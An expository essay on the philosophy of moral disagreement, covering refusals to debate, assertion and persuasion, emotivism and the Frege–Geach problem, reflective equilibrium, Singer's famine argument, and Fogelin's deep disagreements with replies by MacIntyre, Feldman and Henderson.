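# Moral disagreement, refusing to debate, and stating a conviction without arguing for it

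## What it means to say that a question is not up for debate

Moral disagreement is disagreement about what is right or wrong, or how people ought to live. Many people think each side should argue for its view with reasons, and that the better reasons should prevail. Two common practices depart from this. One is the no-debate position, the view that people should not argue over a question, at least in a given setting or with given opponents. The other is plain statement, in which a speaker says what they believe without trying to prove it.

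E. Matteo Diaz took the no-debate position in *I'm Trans, and I'm Not up for Debate*, a 2024 column in Harvard's student newspaper. Diaz wrote that calling trans rights a debate suggests that all opinions about them are "equally deserving of merit and consideration", however ignorant the people who hold them. A marcher in London in 2026, who wanted a pause in the development of advanced AI, stated a conviction without arguing for it. Yeni Şafak reported in *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* that he believed an AI smarter than all humans "could pose a risk to all humans on the planet".

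Neither speaker was debating. Diaz refused to debate but still gave reasons, including research on restroom policies, and ended by inviting readers to a conversation. In the quoted words, the marcher gives no reasons but doesn't refuse a challenge either. Whether either of them behaved reasonably depends on whether the act being judged is refusing to debate or stating a conviction without arguing for it.

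### Arguing, asserting, persuading and refusing

A speaker can do at least four things with the sentence "slavery is wrong", and each has its own kind of success.

A speaker who says a question is not up for debate can still argue for their answer to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* defines an argument as a set of propositions, some of which (the premises) a reasoner offers as reasons for another (the conclusion). For example, the speaker could argue that it is wrong to own a human being as property, that slavery is the ownership of human beings as property, and that slavery is therefore wrong.

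Logicians judge such an argument by two standards. It is valid if the premises could not all be true while the conclusion was false, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of an argument that is valid but worthless: every toaster is golden, and every golden object is a time-travel device, so toasters are time-travel devices. The conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but the premises are false.

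These definitions have two consequences for refusing to debate. First, a bad argument does not make its conclusion false. Another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that John Paul II is a pope because all popes live at the Vatican and he lives there. The argument is invalid, since a gardener could live there too, but its conclusion was true while John Paul II was pope. So someone who refutes an argument against slavery has not shown that slavery is acceptable. Second, if a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. A person who knows that the conclusion is false can infer this before finding the false premise.

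Many good arguments are not meant to be valid. If 97% of the Republicans in a town voted for a certain candidate and Jones is a Republican there, then Jones probably voted for that candidate, but he may not have. An inductive argument like this can have true premises and good reasoning and still have a false conclusion.

A sound argument may still not help anyone in doubt. "Slavery is wrong, therefore slavery is wrong" is sound if slavery is wrong, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's structural account, it is not even an argument, because the reasoner has no ground for the premise that is independent of the conclusion. The argument about property does better, but a slaveholder would still reject its first premise.

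A speaker can assert that slavery is wrong without arguing for it. To assert something is to claim that it is so and to take responsibility for its truth. Philosophers differ over what that responsibility involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* compares Charles Sanders Peirce's view with later ones. Peirce thought that the speaker becomes liable to a moral or social penalty if the claim turns out false and there is no good excuse. For Robert Brandom, the speaker must defend the claim against legitimate challenges, and hearers may in turn claim whatever follows from it. John MacFarlane's version lets the speaker pass the burden of defending the claim to someone else whose word it rests on. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* does something close to this when it attributes its warning of extinction to "top experts".

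An assertion can succeed even if nobody believes it. The speaker has still made the claim, and the claim is good if it is true and, on many accounts, if the speaker has adequate grounds for it.

Persuading differs from arguing because it requires a change in the hearer. To persuade someone that slavery is wrong is to change what that person believes or feels about slavery, and a novel or a photograph may do this as well as a proof. J. L. Austin, the philosopher who founded the theory of speech acts, distinguished what a speaker does in saying something (asserting, warning, arguing) from what the speaker brings about by saying it (convincing, frightening). By his test, saying "I argue that slavery is wrong" performs the act it names, but saying "I convince you that slavery is wrong" does not, since the hearer may remain unconvinced. An argument can therefore be sound without persuading its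 audience, or persuade them despite being fallacious. Some arguments are not addressed to an audience at all, as when a person collects the reasons for a hypothesis to find out whether it holds up.

Finally, the speaker can refuse to debate by saying, "Slavery is wrong, and I will not debate it." The speaker asserts that slavery is wrong, but the refusal is a separate act, and whether it succeeds depends on its purpose. If the speaker wants to save time, it succeeds once the conversation ends. If the speaker wants to show bystanders that decent people consider the matter closed, it succeeds only if they understand it that way, and they may instead conclude that the speaker has no answer.

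On Brandom's and MacFarlane's accounts, someone who asserts something is responsible for answering only appropriate challenges to it. "How do you know?" may be inappropriate when the parties have already settled the point. So a speaker who says "this is not up for debate" may be claiming that the challenge is inappropriate. That claim can be true or false, and it needs support.

### Four grounds for refusing

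People give at least four kinds of reasons for saying that a question is not up for debate, often several at once. The reasons rest on different facts, but they are easy to confuse because they all lead to the same refusal to debate.

One ground for refusing to debate a question is that the parties share too little for argument to work. An argument has to start from something both sides accept, and each side has to recognise the other's evidence as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) notes that argument has little prospect of bringing people together when they do not even agree on what counts as a compelling reason. It makes this point in connection with Robert Fogelin's idea of deep disagreement, a clash over the basic commitments that arguing normally takes for granted. Showing that two parties share too little does not establish which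 of them is right, since an abolitionist and a slaveholder can cite the lack of common ground with equal justification. The person refusing might also argue fruitfully with somebody else.

A person may also refuse to debate a question because they claim to know that the opposing conclusion is false. If they are right, any argument for that conclusion is misleading, because it has a false premise, a bad step, or true premises that happen to point the wrong way. Listening to it is then risky and offers little benefit, since most people are poor at spotting fallacies in subjects they know little about. Jeremy Fantl (2018), a philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that engaging with incorrect but seductive arguments can make a person's beliefs less accurate. This reason for refusing depends on whether the person really has the knowledge they claim. An abolitionist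 and a slaveholder may both claim it, but they cannot both be right, and feeling certain does not settle which of them is.

A person may instead refuse to debate a question on the grounds that inquiry has settled it. This is different from one person knowing the answer. A witness who saw who broke a window knows who did it, even though the court has yet to decide. Mathematicians may also have settled a question that most people could not answer. To show that a question is settled, one has to show that the evidence and the competent arguments support one side, which can be true even while much of the public still disputes the matter. Moral questions raise a prior difficulty, since people disagree about who the competent judges are.

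The remaining ground concerns the act of debating rather than the question itself. Debating may do harm, for example by wearing down the people whose standing is being debated, or by giving an audience the impression that both answers are respectable. It may also show weak commitment. A parent who is offered money for her child and seriously weighs the arguments shows that something is wrong, even if she turns the offer down and nobody is worse off. The claim of harm needs evidence about effects, while the claim about commitment needs an account of what loyalty to a person or a value requires. The claim about commitment also faces the difficulty that people with terrible convictions can be loyal to them too.

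Real refusals tend to combine a point about debating with a point about the question. Diaz objected that a debate gives every opinion equal standing, which is a point about debating, and that it calls into question what he regards as plain truths, which is a point about the question. He would not debate whether trans people deserve rights, but he was ready to discuss how sports could include trans athletes fairly. In another column, he wished for a world in which "disagreements concern policy, not my existence". Refusing to debate a specific question like this is easier to defend than refusing to debate a whole subject.

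Some reasons for refusing to debate need explaining when they are given together. Suppose someone refuses to debate slavery because argument on the subject changes no minds, and adds that a debate would spread pro-slavery views. These reasons seem to conflict, because a debate would spread those views by changing minds. The person could answer that the audience might be persuaded even though the debaters won't be, but they have to say so and have some evidence about the audience.

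### Judging a position without debating its holder

None of the four grounds for refusing a debate is a reason to leave a position unexamined. The difference between debating and examining is easy to miss because "argument" can mean either an exchange of reasons between people or the premises and conclusion that such an exchange produces. Anyone can test the premises and conclusion without debating another person. A historian, for example, can set out the case that slavery's defenders made in the 1850s and find the step at which it fails.

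Declining to debate does not put a person's own view beyond criticism. There are still reasons for and against "Slavery is wrong," and separate reasons for and against the claim that the question is closed. If a critic shows that a premise is false, it is false whether or not the person agreed to listen.

People disagree about how much is lost when someone examines a position alone. John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a position is best tested by people who truly disagree about it. They held that opponents force us to look harder at our beliefs, that the beliefs that survive are better grounded, and that even an opponent who is wrong keeps us alert. A person who reconstructs a hated view alone may also refute only a weak version of it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects a good deal of evidence that arguers rarely behave as the Mills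 hoped. People tend to avoid arguments against their firm beliefs or discredit the source, and discussion within a group can push its members towards more extreme versions of what they already thought.

The evidence weakens the claim that debate reliably improves people's beliefs. It does much less to show that solitary reflection is better, since a person alone can ignore an unwelcome argument just as easily. The Mills' case does establish that people who refuse to debate give up one check on their own errors, and so have reason to look for another, such as reading their best opponents' own writing.

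### Evidence about the quality of evidence

Refusals, invitations to debate and plain statements often affect what people believe without adding any fact about the question itself. They act as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good the evidence, the reasoning or the speaker is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) gives a standard example. Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The data strongly support her answer. Then she sees her altitude and realises she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed. At that altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time.

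The altitude is evidence about whether Aisha can trust her calculation, not about how much fuel is in the tank. It would give her the same reason for doubt if she had concluded that the fuel was too low. Ordinary undermining evidence is more selective. Learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall weakens the belief that the wall is red, but not the belief that it isn't red.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put numbers on such effects. In its odds form it reads:

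posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose an air traffic controller, who cannot see a plane's gauges, thinks the odds that it has enough fuel are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The pilot then radios that she has enough. Assume that, with a clear head, she would report this in 90% of the cases where it was true and 10% of the cases where it was false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 4, and the controller's probability rises to about 69%.

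Now the controller learns the altitude. If the pilot is as likely to be wrong as right, she would report enough fuel 50% of the time whether or not she had it. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the controller learns nothing from her report. The same is true if a pilot reports enough fuel on every flight, however sincerely, because she would also report it with a nearly empty tank.

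This is uncontroversial for the controller, but philosophers disagree about whether Aisha should treat her own conclusion the same way, because she can see the gauges, and their readings still support her answer. Many think she should set her calculation aside and lower her confidence. Others, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls steadfasters, think she should dismiss the worry about hypoxia and keep both her belief and her trust in it. Level-splitters recommend the strange combination of still believing she has enough fuel and also believing that her evidence probably does not support this.

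## How an argument can bear on a moral claim

One argument against slavery is that it is wrong because owning a human being is wrong. That premise is itself a moral claim. A slaveholder who rejects it can ask for an argument for it, and the new argument will need a moral premise too. Some twentieth-century philosophers concluded that moral reasoning can go no further than premises like this one, because they are based only on feelings, which nobody can refute.

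### The claim that people never dispute values

A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" shows the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror would, and may stir the hearer to feel the same. This theory, called emotivism, differs from the view that moral judgements report the speaker's feelings. The report "I am in pain" can be false, but Ayer thought that moral judgements, like a cry of pain, are neither true nor false.

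Ayer held that a statement which is not true by definition means something only if observation could count for or against it, and he knew of no observation that could decide between two people's basic moral principles. Some moralists say they simply know that their judgements are correct. Ayer replied that their opponents can say the same, and that how certain each side feels is a matter of psychology.

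G. E. Moore had already argued that people could not dispute about values if moral judgements merely reported feelings. Suppose one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice. If they mean only that one approves of thrift and the other doesn't, both can be telling the truth and they have nothing to dispute. Moore thought it obvious that people do have such disputes, so he rejected the theory. Ayer's own theory had the same consequence, and he accepted it. He claimed that people never really dispute about values, only about facts, such as what someone intended or what an action was likely to cause. They hope that an opponent who gets the facts right will come to share their attitude. This often works, because most opponents have had the same moral education. If an opponent grants every fact and still disagrees, people stop arguing and call his moral sense distorted, which for Ayer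 meant only that his values differ from theirs.

Ayer allowed one other kind of argument. If a man disapproves of all actions of a certain type, someone can show him that a particular action is of that type, and consistency then requires him to disapprove of it. Ayer thought nobody could argue for the general disapproval itself. He challenged doubters to imagine an argument about values that was not really about logic or fact.

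Two people quarrelling over thrift seem to have a real dispute, and the American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave emotivists a better account of it. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest, which he later called disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied and at least one of them wants to change the other's. For example, one person wants to go to the cinema tonight and the other wants to hear a symphony. They can still give each other reasons. One mentions that a Garbo film is showing, and the other replies that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Each hopes that a new belief will change what the other wants.

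Moral disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, but Stevenson (1963) thought that attitudes determine which facts are relevant and when the dispute ends. His example in *Facts and Values* is a union that says workers ought to be paid more and a company that says they ought not. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant even if it is true, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the present wage. The argument ends if the company accepts the higher wage, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living, but continues if they agree on every fact and the company still refuses.

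At that point reasons may fail, as in Stevenson's example of a sympathetic man and a cold one who disagree about unemployment relief but agree about all its consequences. Stevenson wrote that no rational method could settle the dispute, but that there was still a "way", since the sympathetic man can describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other comes to see them differently. Stevenson saw no reason to scorn this, because people's characters grow through such contact. His 1944 book *Ethics and Language* also classed repetition, metaphor and emotive wording as persuasion. Redefining a word that carries praise is persuasion too, as when someone insists that true "culture" means imagination and originality to win admiration for a friend with little schooling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Yale denied him tenure, apparently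 because he had concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational solution.

Stevenson counted any factual statement as a reason if the speaker thinks it likely to alter attitudes. His colleague Richard Brandt objected that this is too broad. A man might turn against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club, but most people would say that this has nothing to do with whether socialised medicine is right. Stevenson answered that these people would be making their own moral judgement about what ought to influence the man, whereas he was only describing what does. The answer is consistent, but it means that his theory does not explain how a good reason differs from an effective one, which anyone deciding whether to debate a moral question needs to know.

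### The Frege–Geach problem

The best-known objection to emotivism starts from the fact that a sentence can keep its meaning after "if" even though the speaker is not asserting it. A person who says "If there are canals on Mars, then Mars is inhabited" has not said that there are canals on Mars, but the words "there are canals on Mars" mean the same as they would in a flat assertion. P. T. Geach, in *Assertion* (1965), credited this point to the logician Gottlob Frege and used it against the idea that calling an act bad is simply condemning it.

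Suppose a father reasons as follows. If it is bad to do something, it is bad to get your little brother to do it. It is bad to torment the cat. So it is bad to get your little brother to torment the cat. This argument is valid only if "bad" has the same meaning throughout. Every bank lends money, and this river has a bank, but it does not follow that part of the river lends money, because "bank" has changed its meaning. In the father's first premise, "bad" cannot express disapproval, because he is not yet disapproving of anything. He would say the same "if" sentence about an action he thought harmless. So if "bad" merely expresses disapproval in the second premise, its meaning has changed and the argument fails. Since the argument plainly does not fail, Geach concluded that the meaning of "bad" is not the act of condemning.

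Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, illustrates the difficulty by comparing "wrong", as Ayer understood it, to "dammit". Philosophers normally explain what a complex sentence means, and what follows from it, in terms of what would make its parts true. If nothing would make "stealing is wrong" true, they need another way to explain every sentence built from it, such as "stealing is not wrong" or a sentence that begins "if stealing is wrong".

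The objection is also a problem for the one kind of moral argument that Ayer allowed. He held that a person who condemns a type of action must, to be consistent, condemn each instance of it. But two exclamations cannot contradict each other as two statements can, so he needed to explain what makes a set of feelings inconsistent.

R. M. Hare had tried to supply something like this before Geach wrote. He treated moral judgements as akin to commands, which do have a logic. Someone told to take all the boxes to the station can infer that he is to take this one once he is shown that it is one of the boxes. According to the New World Encyclopedia, Hare meant to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson encouraged. Geach credited him with facing the problem but denied that any logic of commands covered the case of the little brother. We can say "if tormenting the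 cat is bad" but not "if don't torment the cat", because a command doesn't even fit into an "if" clause.

Later emotivists, who generally call themselves expressivists, try to explain moral reasoning through the states of mind that moral sentences express. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) describes Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism" as the programme most of them follow. It aims to show that people who are only expressing attitudes can still be entitled to talk and reason as if they were stating facts. One of Blackburn's early proposals was a logic of attitudes, in which the father's "if" sentence expresses disapproval of condemning an action while tolerating getting one's brother to do it. A boy who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion has the combination of attitudes he disapproves of.

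But this looks like the wrong kind of fault, because a man who disapproves of smoking and smokes falls short of his own standards without contradicting himself. D'Aversa notes in *Moral Arguments and the Frege-Geach problem* (2018) that Crispin Wright and G. F. Schueler questioned whether attitudes resembling desires can stand in logical relations at all.

Negation raises a further puzzle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* lists among expressivism's main difficulties. Anna may fail to think that lying is wrong, she may think that lying is not wrong, or she may think that not lying is wrong. An expressivist can describe the first as not disapproving of lying and the third as disapproving of not lying, but disapproval alone gives no way to describe the second. The expressivist can add a separate attitude of tolerating lying, but still has the original problem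 of explaining why tolerating lying is inconsistent with disapproving of it.

Hybrid theories avoid some of this by saying that moral sentences express a belief as well as an attitude. Suppose a speaker disapproves of whatever causes needless suffering. When she calls an action bad, she expresses this disapproval and the belief that the action causes needless suffering. The beliefs can then account for the logical relations between moral sentences. But suppose another speaker disapproves of whatever offends God. When one calls an action bad and the other denies it, they may be expressing beliefs about different things, and it is again hard to say what they disagree about.

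Geach's argument shows that moral sentences can serve as premises, and that a theory of their meaning has to allow for this. Expressivists accept that requirement and are trying to meet it. People can therefore test a moral argument for validity without first deciding what moral words mean. But Geach's argument does not show that any moral claim is true, or that there are moral facts for such claims to describe. Ayer's other point also still holds. People can use logic to derive one moral claim from another, but not to establish the claim they start from.

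### What arguments can do with what people already accept

Many moral judgements rest partly on factual beliefs, which an opponent can correct. Someone who supports a tax because he thinks it spares the poor loses his reason for supporting it when he learns that it falls mainly on them. Evidence can settle such points as firmly as any others, but the judgement changes only if it really depended on the mistake. In an example of Stevenson's, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers and wants to play anyway, so more accident statistics will not persuade him.

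An opponent may instead show that a person's own views cannot all be true. A boy might grant Geach's two premises and still see nothing wrong in getting his brother to torment the cat. He then has to give up at least one of these opinions, and he cannot dismiss the conflict as a matter of taste, because the opinions are all his own. But logic does not determine which one he should give up. He could become consistent by deciding that tormenting the cat is fine, so pointing out an inconsistency improves someone's views only when he is surer of the better ones.

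Analogies put similar pressure on people who have not committed to a general principle. The arguer describes a case that the opponent judges in a certain way, claims that the disputed case is like it, and asks for the same judgement. The opponent can always point to some difference between the cases, and the dispute is then about whether that difference matters morally, as it was with Brandt's example of the club. An analogy can show that an opponent needs to defend a distinction, but not that the distinction is indefensible.

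A moral principle can be tested against cases, much like any other generalisation. One genuine exception refutes "people must always keep their promises", and a doctor breaking a lunch appointment to treat an accident victim seems to be one. But the test is only as reliable as the judgement about the case, and a determined defender of the principle can insist that the doctor does wrong. A principle that survives every case people have thought of so far may still be false.

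Ayer could say that all this is logic applied to opinions people already hold. But when a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, a person has to decide which is more credible, and logic and further facts about the world won't settle that. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described how people might make this decision well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls his method the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A Harvard University handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), sets out the basic version. A person starts with their moral judgements, filters out the unreliable ones and looks for principles that explain the rest. Where principles and judgements conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the principles and judgements agree. In the wide version, the person also considers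 rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them.

Someone might believe that she should always keep her promises. The case of the doctor persuades her that she may break a promise to prevent serious harm. But this new principle seems to let her default on a debt to a rich lender and give the money to famine relief, which she had thought wrong. She may refine the principle again, perhaps by treating debts differently from promises to meet for lunch, or she may decide that her view of debts was only a habit. Either way, she has compared her opinions with one another and can explain them.

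Coherent opinions can still be mistaken. Rawls tried to exclude some bad starting points by setting aside judgements people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. This excludes a slaveholder's opinion of slavery, but also the slave's, since the slave stands to gain from abolition. Two people who begin with different considered judgements may also each reach an equilibrium that the other rejects. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, reports the view of Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji that a worked-out ethical position is normally hard to dislodge with considerations its holder accepts as legitimate. Critics have called the method too vague to follow. Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, respond with a formal model in which a theory is meant to systematise an agent's commitments. The model makes the method less vague, but does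 not by itself ensure that people who start with different commitments will reach the same position.

### Singer's drowning child

Peter Singer's case for famine relief uses most of these methods. When Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people from East Bengal as destitute refugees, and he thought richer countries could prevent most of their further suffering. The argument, split into the four premises that a *Study Guide* to the essay distinguishes, runs roughly like this:

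1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. Affluent people can prevent some of this by giving money.
3. They can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. People who can prevent something bad without such a sacrifice ought to do so.

It follows that affluent people ought to give. Singer meant that not giving is wrong, which is a stronger claim than most people's view that giving is generous but optional.

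Singer's example of a drowning child supports the fourth premise. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in, although he will muddy his clothes, and Singer's principle explains why. Love of All Wisdom's *Of drowning children near and far I* (2015) points out that the Chinese philosopher Mencius used the same image thousands of years earlier to show that people naturally feel alarm and compassion for others. Singer also needs the claim that the man would do wrong to walk on, which few people deny. But one case does not prove a principle, since narrower principles also require the man to save the child.

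The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Hardly anyone rejects the first premise. Someone who does must hold that there is nothing bad about a child starving, and will find it hard to say what is bad about a child drowning. Singer did not argue for this premise, although his argument depends on it. He declined to debate it, writing that those who disagreed with it need read no further.

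The second premise is factual. An opponent may say that aid never reaches the hungry, or that it does more harm than good. This objection doesn't challenge the moral principle, and it has to hold for every available way of giving, because a donor can respond to one wasteful charity by choosing another. The opponent also has to drop the objection if the evidence goes against it.

To reject the third premise, an opponent has to name something that matters about as much as what the money would prevent. An operation for one's own child might matter that much, but it is hard to believe that a new coat does. This objection can therefore help excuse people from making large gifts, but it does little to excuse those who give nothing. Singer also offered a weaker version of his principle, which requires people to act only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This version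 would demand less, but a new coat would hardly count as morally significant either.

Most serious opposition therefore concerns the fourth premise. Some people hold that our only duty is to do no harm. This fits the ordinary view of charity, but *Peter Singer, Famine, Affluence and Morality*, an online guide to the essay, points out that it also implies the man at the pond may watch the child drown. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give up the view or weaken it.

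Others accept a duty to rescue but look for a difference between the pond and the famine, such as the refugees being much farther away than the child. Singer denied that distance in itself makes a moral difference. An opponent who thinks it does should be ready to say that a man far away who sees the child through a camera, and could save it by pressing a button, has less of a duty than the man on the bank. The child is also more noticeable because the man on the bank can see and hear it. This may explain why people are more moved by its danger, but another argument is needed to show that they owe it more.

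The number of people in need gives rise to a better objection. Suppose that each rescue costs a person one per cent of their present income. The first costs them little, but after fifty they have lost half of it, and at each step the next one per cent still seems less important than a life. Under Singer's original principle, they must keep giving until a further gift would mean sacrificing something comparable to what it prevents. An opponent can reply that people must make sacrifices only up to some reasonable total. But this implies that someone who has given enough over the years may walk past a drowning child today, even if saving the child would only muddy their clothes. The opponent could exempt emergencies from the limit, but would then have to explain why a famine is not an emergency. Even with a limit, people who have given nothing still ought to give something.

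Experiments can test whether people who accept the argument go on to give. The argument itself may lead someone who began by saying that charity is optional to defend a limit on what each person must sacrifice. That disagreement is narrower, and both sides know more about what their answers commit them to. But more facts about famine will not settle where the limit lies, and each side can make its view consistent. Some people will be surer that nobody has to give away half their income than that nobody may walk past the child, and others will be surer of the second claim.

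## Disagreement that survives argument

Two people who have argued through Singer's premises may still disagree about how much a person has to give away. But they agree about much else, including that it is bad for a child to die and that evidence can show whether aid works. The American philosopher Robert Fogelin thought that some moral disputes lack even this much common ground, and that argument cannot resolve them.

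### Fogelin's argument

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, Fogelin (2005) discusses a disagreement about a shopping trip. A driver explains that he chose his route so that he could pick up the fish last. A passenger objects that they should go to the supermarket last, so that the ice cream doesn't melt. The driver says that the traffic that way is terrible at this time of day, and the passenger reminds him that it is Saturday. Each remark works as a reason only because both of them know the local roads, prefer fresh fish to rotten fish and want their ice cream frozen, though neither of them says so.

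People also need shared ways of settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year can look it up, and someone may be able to show that the record book is wrong. But someone who asks why anyone should trust record books at all is rejecting the method, and Fogelin thought that the others would dismiss this challenge rather than answer it. Even rude criticism of an opponent relies on common ground. Calling a man pig-headed means saying that he is resisting reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less at stake.

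Fogelin called an exchange "normal" when the parties share enough beliefs, preferences and procedures for argument to work. He argued that the less normal an exchange is, the less possible it is to argue. This is stronger than saying that some arguments never end. If arguing means appealing to what the other person already accepts, and that person accepts nothing relevant, the speaker may keep using words like "proves" and "therefore", but to no purpose.

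A disagreement is deep in Fogelin's sense when the parties' basic commitments clash. He called these commitments framework propositions. The parties may be unbiased, consistent and careful, and still disagree. A dispute can be furious, or never end because one side is stubborn, without being deep in this sense.

Abortion was one of Fogelin's examples. Opponents can agree about when a foetus's heart starts to beat and when it could survive outside the womb. They can also agree that human life is sacred. They still disagree about whether the foetus has the moral status of a person, and he thought that neither the biological facts nor principles about how to treat persons could settle that.

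Fogelin's other example was quotas that reserve places for a minority. Critics call them unfair because they help some people who never suffered from prejudice, miss others who did, and burden individuals who gained nothing from past discrimination. Defenders can accept all of this, but they reply that the white majority attacked black people as a group, so one group now has a claim against the other. The critics assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while the defenders assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin could not see how anyone would decide between these assumptions.

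Fogelin argued that framework propositions don't stand alone, so people can't simply bring one into the open and debate it in isolation. Someone who believes that an immortal soul enters the embryo at conception, for example, holds that belief as part of a religious tradition, along with a view of revelation and a way of living. Arguing against the belief means arguing against the whole system, which includes its own standards for what counts as a good reason.

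Fogelin took this idea from *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes from the last years of his life. Wittgenstein imagined meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. We could give them reasons for preferring physics, but he asked how far those reasons would go, since these people don't recognise reasons of that kind. "At the end of reasons comes persuasion", he wrote, and he compared this to missionaries converting natives. Persuasion here means changing someone's mind by means other than reasons.

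Fogelin did not think that deep disagreements were common, or that they cut people off from each other entirely. For example, a man who thinks conservation is impious because the second coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases. Fogelin also saw a reason not to turn to persuasion at once. People who argue in the normal way claim to rely on common ground, and others can hold them to that claim.

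### MacIntyre on interminable debate

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) describes moral debate in much the same way but gives a historical explanation. MacIntyre sets out three arguments about abortion. One person says that people have rights over their own bodies, so a pregnant woman may decide for herself. Another says that he cannot wish that his own mother had had an abortion, so he cannot consistently deny others the right to life he claims for himself. A third says that an embryo differs from a newborn only in being at an earlier stage, so if infanticide is murder, abortion is too.

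Each of these arguments is valid, or could easily be made so. But one starts from a right, another from a test of consistency and the third from a law against killing the innocent, and MacIntyre thought that modern societies have no agreed way of weighing such premises against one another. Once the speakers have traced their conclusions back to their premises, they can only assert those premises to each other. He suggested that this may be why moral debate so often sounds shrill.

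MacIntyre traced the three premises to John Locke, Immanuel Kant and Thomas Aquinas. Each premise originally belonged to a larger body of thought that supported it, and modern speakers have inherited the premises without the rest. He compared these speakers to people who, after a catastrophe has destroyed science, recite surviving scraps of physics without knowing what the scraps were for. He thought emotivism was false as an account of what moral words mean but close to the truth about how people now use them.

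If MacIntyre is right, moral debate is interminable because of a particular culture's history, and people who shared a living tradition could settle more of their disputes. But a shared tradition is not enough, since American Christians before the Civil War quoted the same Bible for and against slavery. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre also described how one tradition might defeat another without any neutral premises. Followers of the rival tradition may run into problems they cannot solve by their own standards, and may come to see that the other tradition explains this failure better than theirs does. They could then rationally change frameworks, which Fogelin's argument seems to rule out.

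### Whether argument can resolve a deep disagreement

The epistemologist Richard Feldman thought that Fogelin had overlooked one way of resolving a disagreement. In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman first separates what people will do from what they should do, since a stubborn person may reject a good argument and a timid one may give in to a bad one. For Feldman, a disagreement can be rationally resolved if some way of presenting the arguments and evidence ought to end it, whether or not it would.

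A disagreement can end in three ways: both people come to believe the claim, both come to reject it, or both suspend judgement. Suppose two people disagree about who won the 1955 World Series. One finds a trusted encyclopedia that supports his answer, and the other finds an equally trusted one that supports hers. Both should suspend judgement until they discover which book is wrong, whichever book each of them read first. If they do, they no longer disagree, although they still don't know who won. Feldman described this as resolving the disagreement without resolving the issue.

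He applied the same reasoning to the claim that groups have moral standing. A person's evidence, taken as a whole, supports this claim, counts against it or is neutral. Two people who compare their evidence should therefore end up with the same attitude, even if that attitude is to suspend judgement.

Feldman considered three defenses of Fogelin. One is that each side may have evidence it cannot convey to the other. Feldman replied that people can at least report that they have such evidence, and that the report should carry much the same weight as the evidence itself. This reply is doubtful for some of the disputes that interested Fogelin. For example, a believer who reports a religious experience gives an atheist little reason to change his mind, because the atheist doubts that such experiences reveal anything.

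Another defence is that people may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Feldman replied that the parties could then discuss what the evidence supports. If they decided that both conclusions were reasonable, neither could easily say what the other had got wrong. The last defence is that framework propositions lie beyond evidence. Feldman pointed out that people do change their minds about such propositions because of arguments. And if no framework is better supported than another, nobody has grounds for thinking their own is correct, so they should suspend judgement about that too.

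Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Feldman's proposal is too easy. Suppose one person is certain that a foetus is a person and another is certain that it isn't. If both suspend judgement, they agree only that it either is or isn't a person, which tells them nothing. Henderson calls an argument productive if it increases the relevant common ground between the parties, and says they reach a substantial resolution when they agree on the propositions that matter to the issue. In her view, Fogelin was asking whether argument could produce such a resolution, and Feldman's proposal doesn't show that it can.

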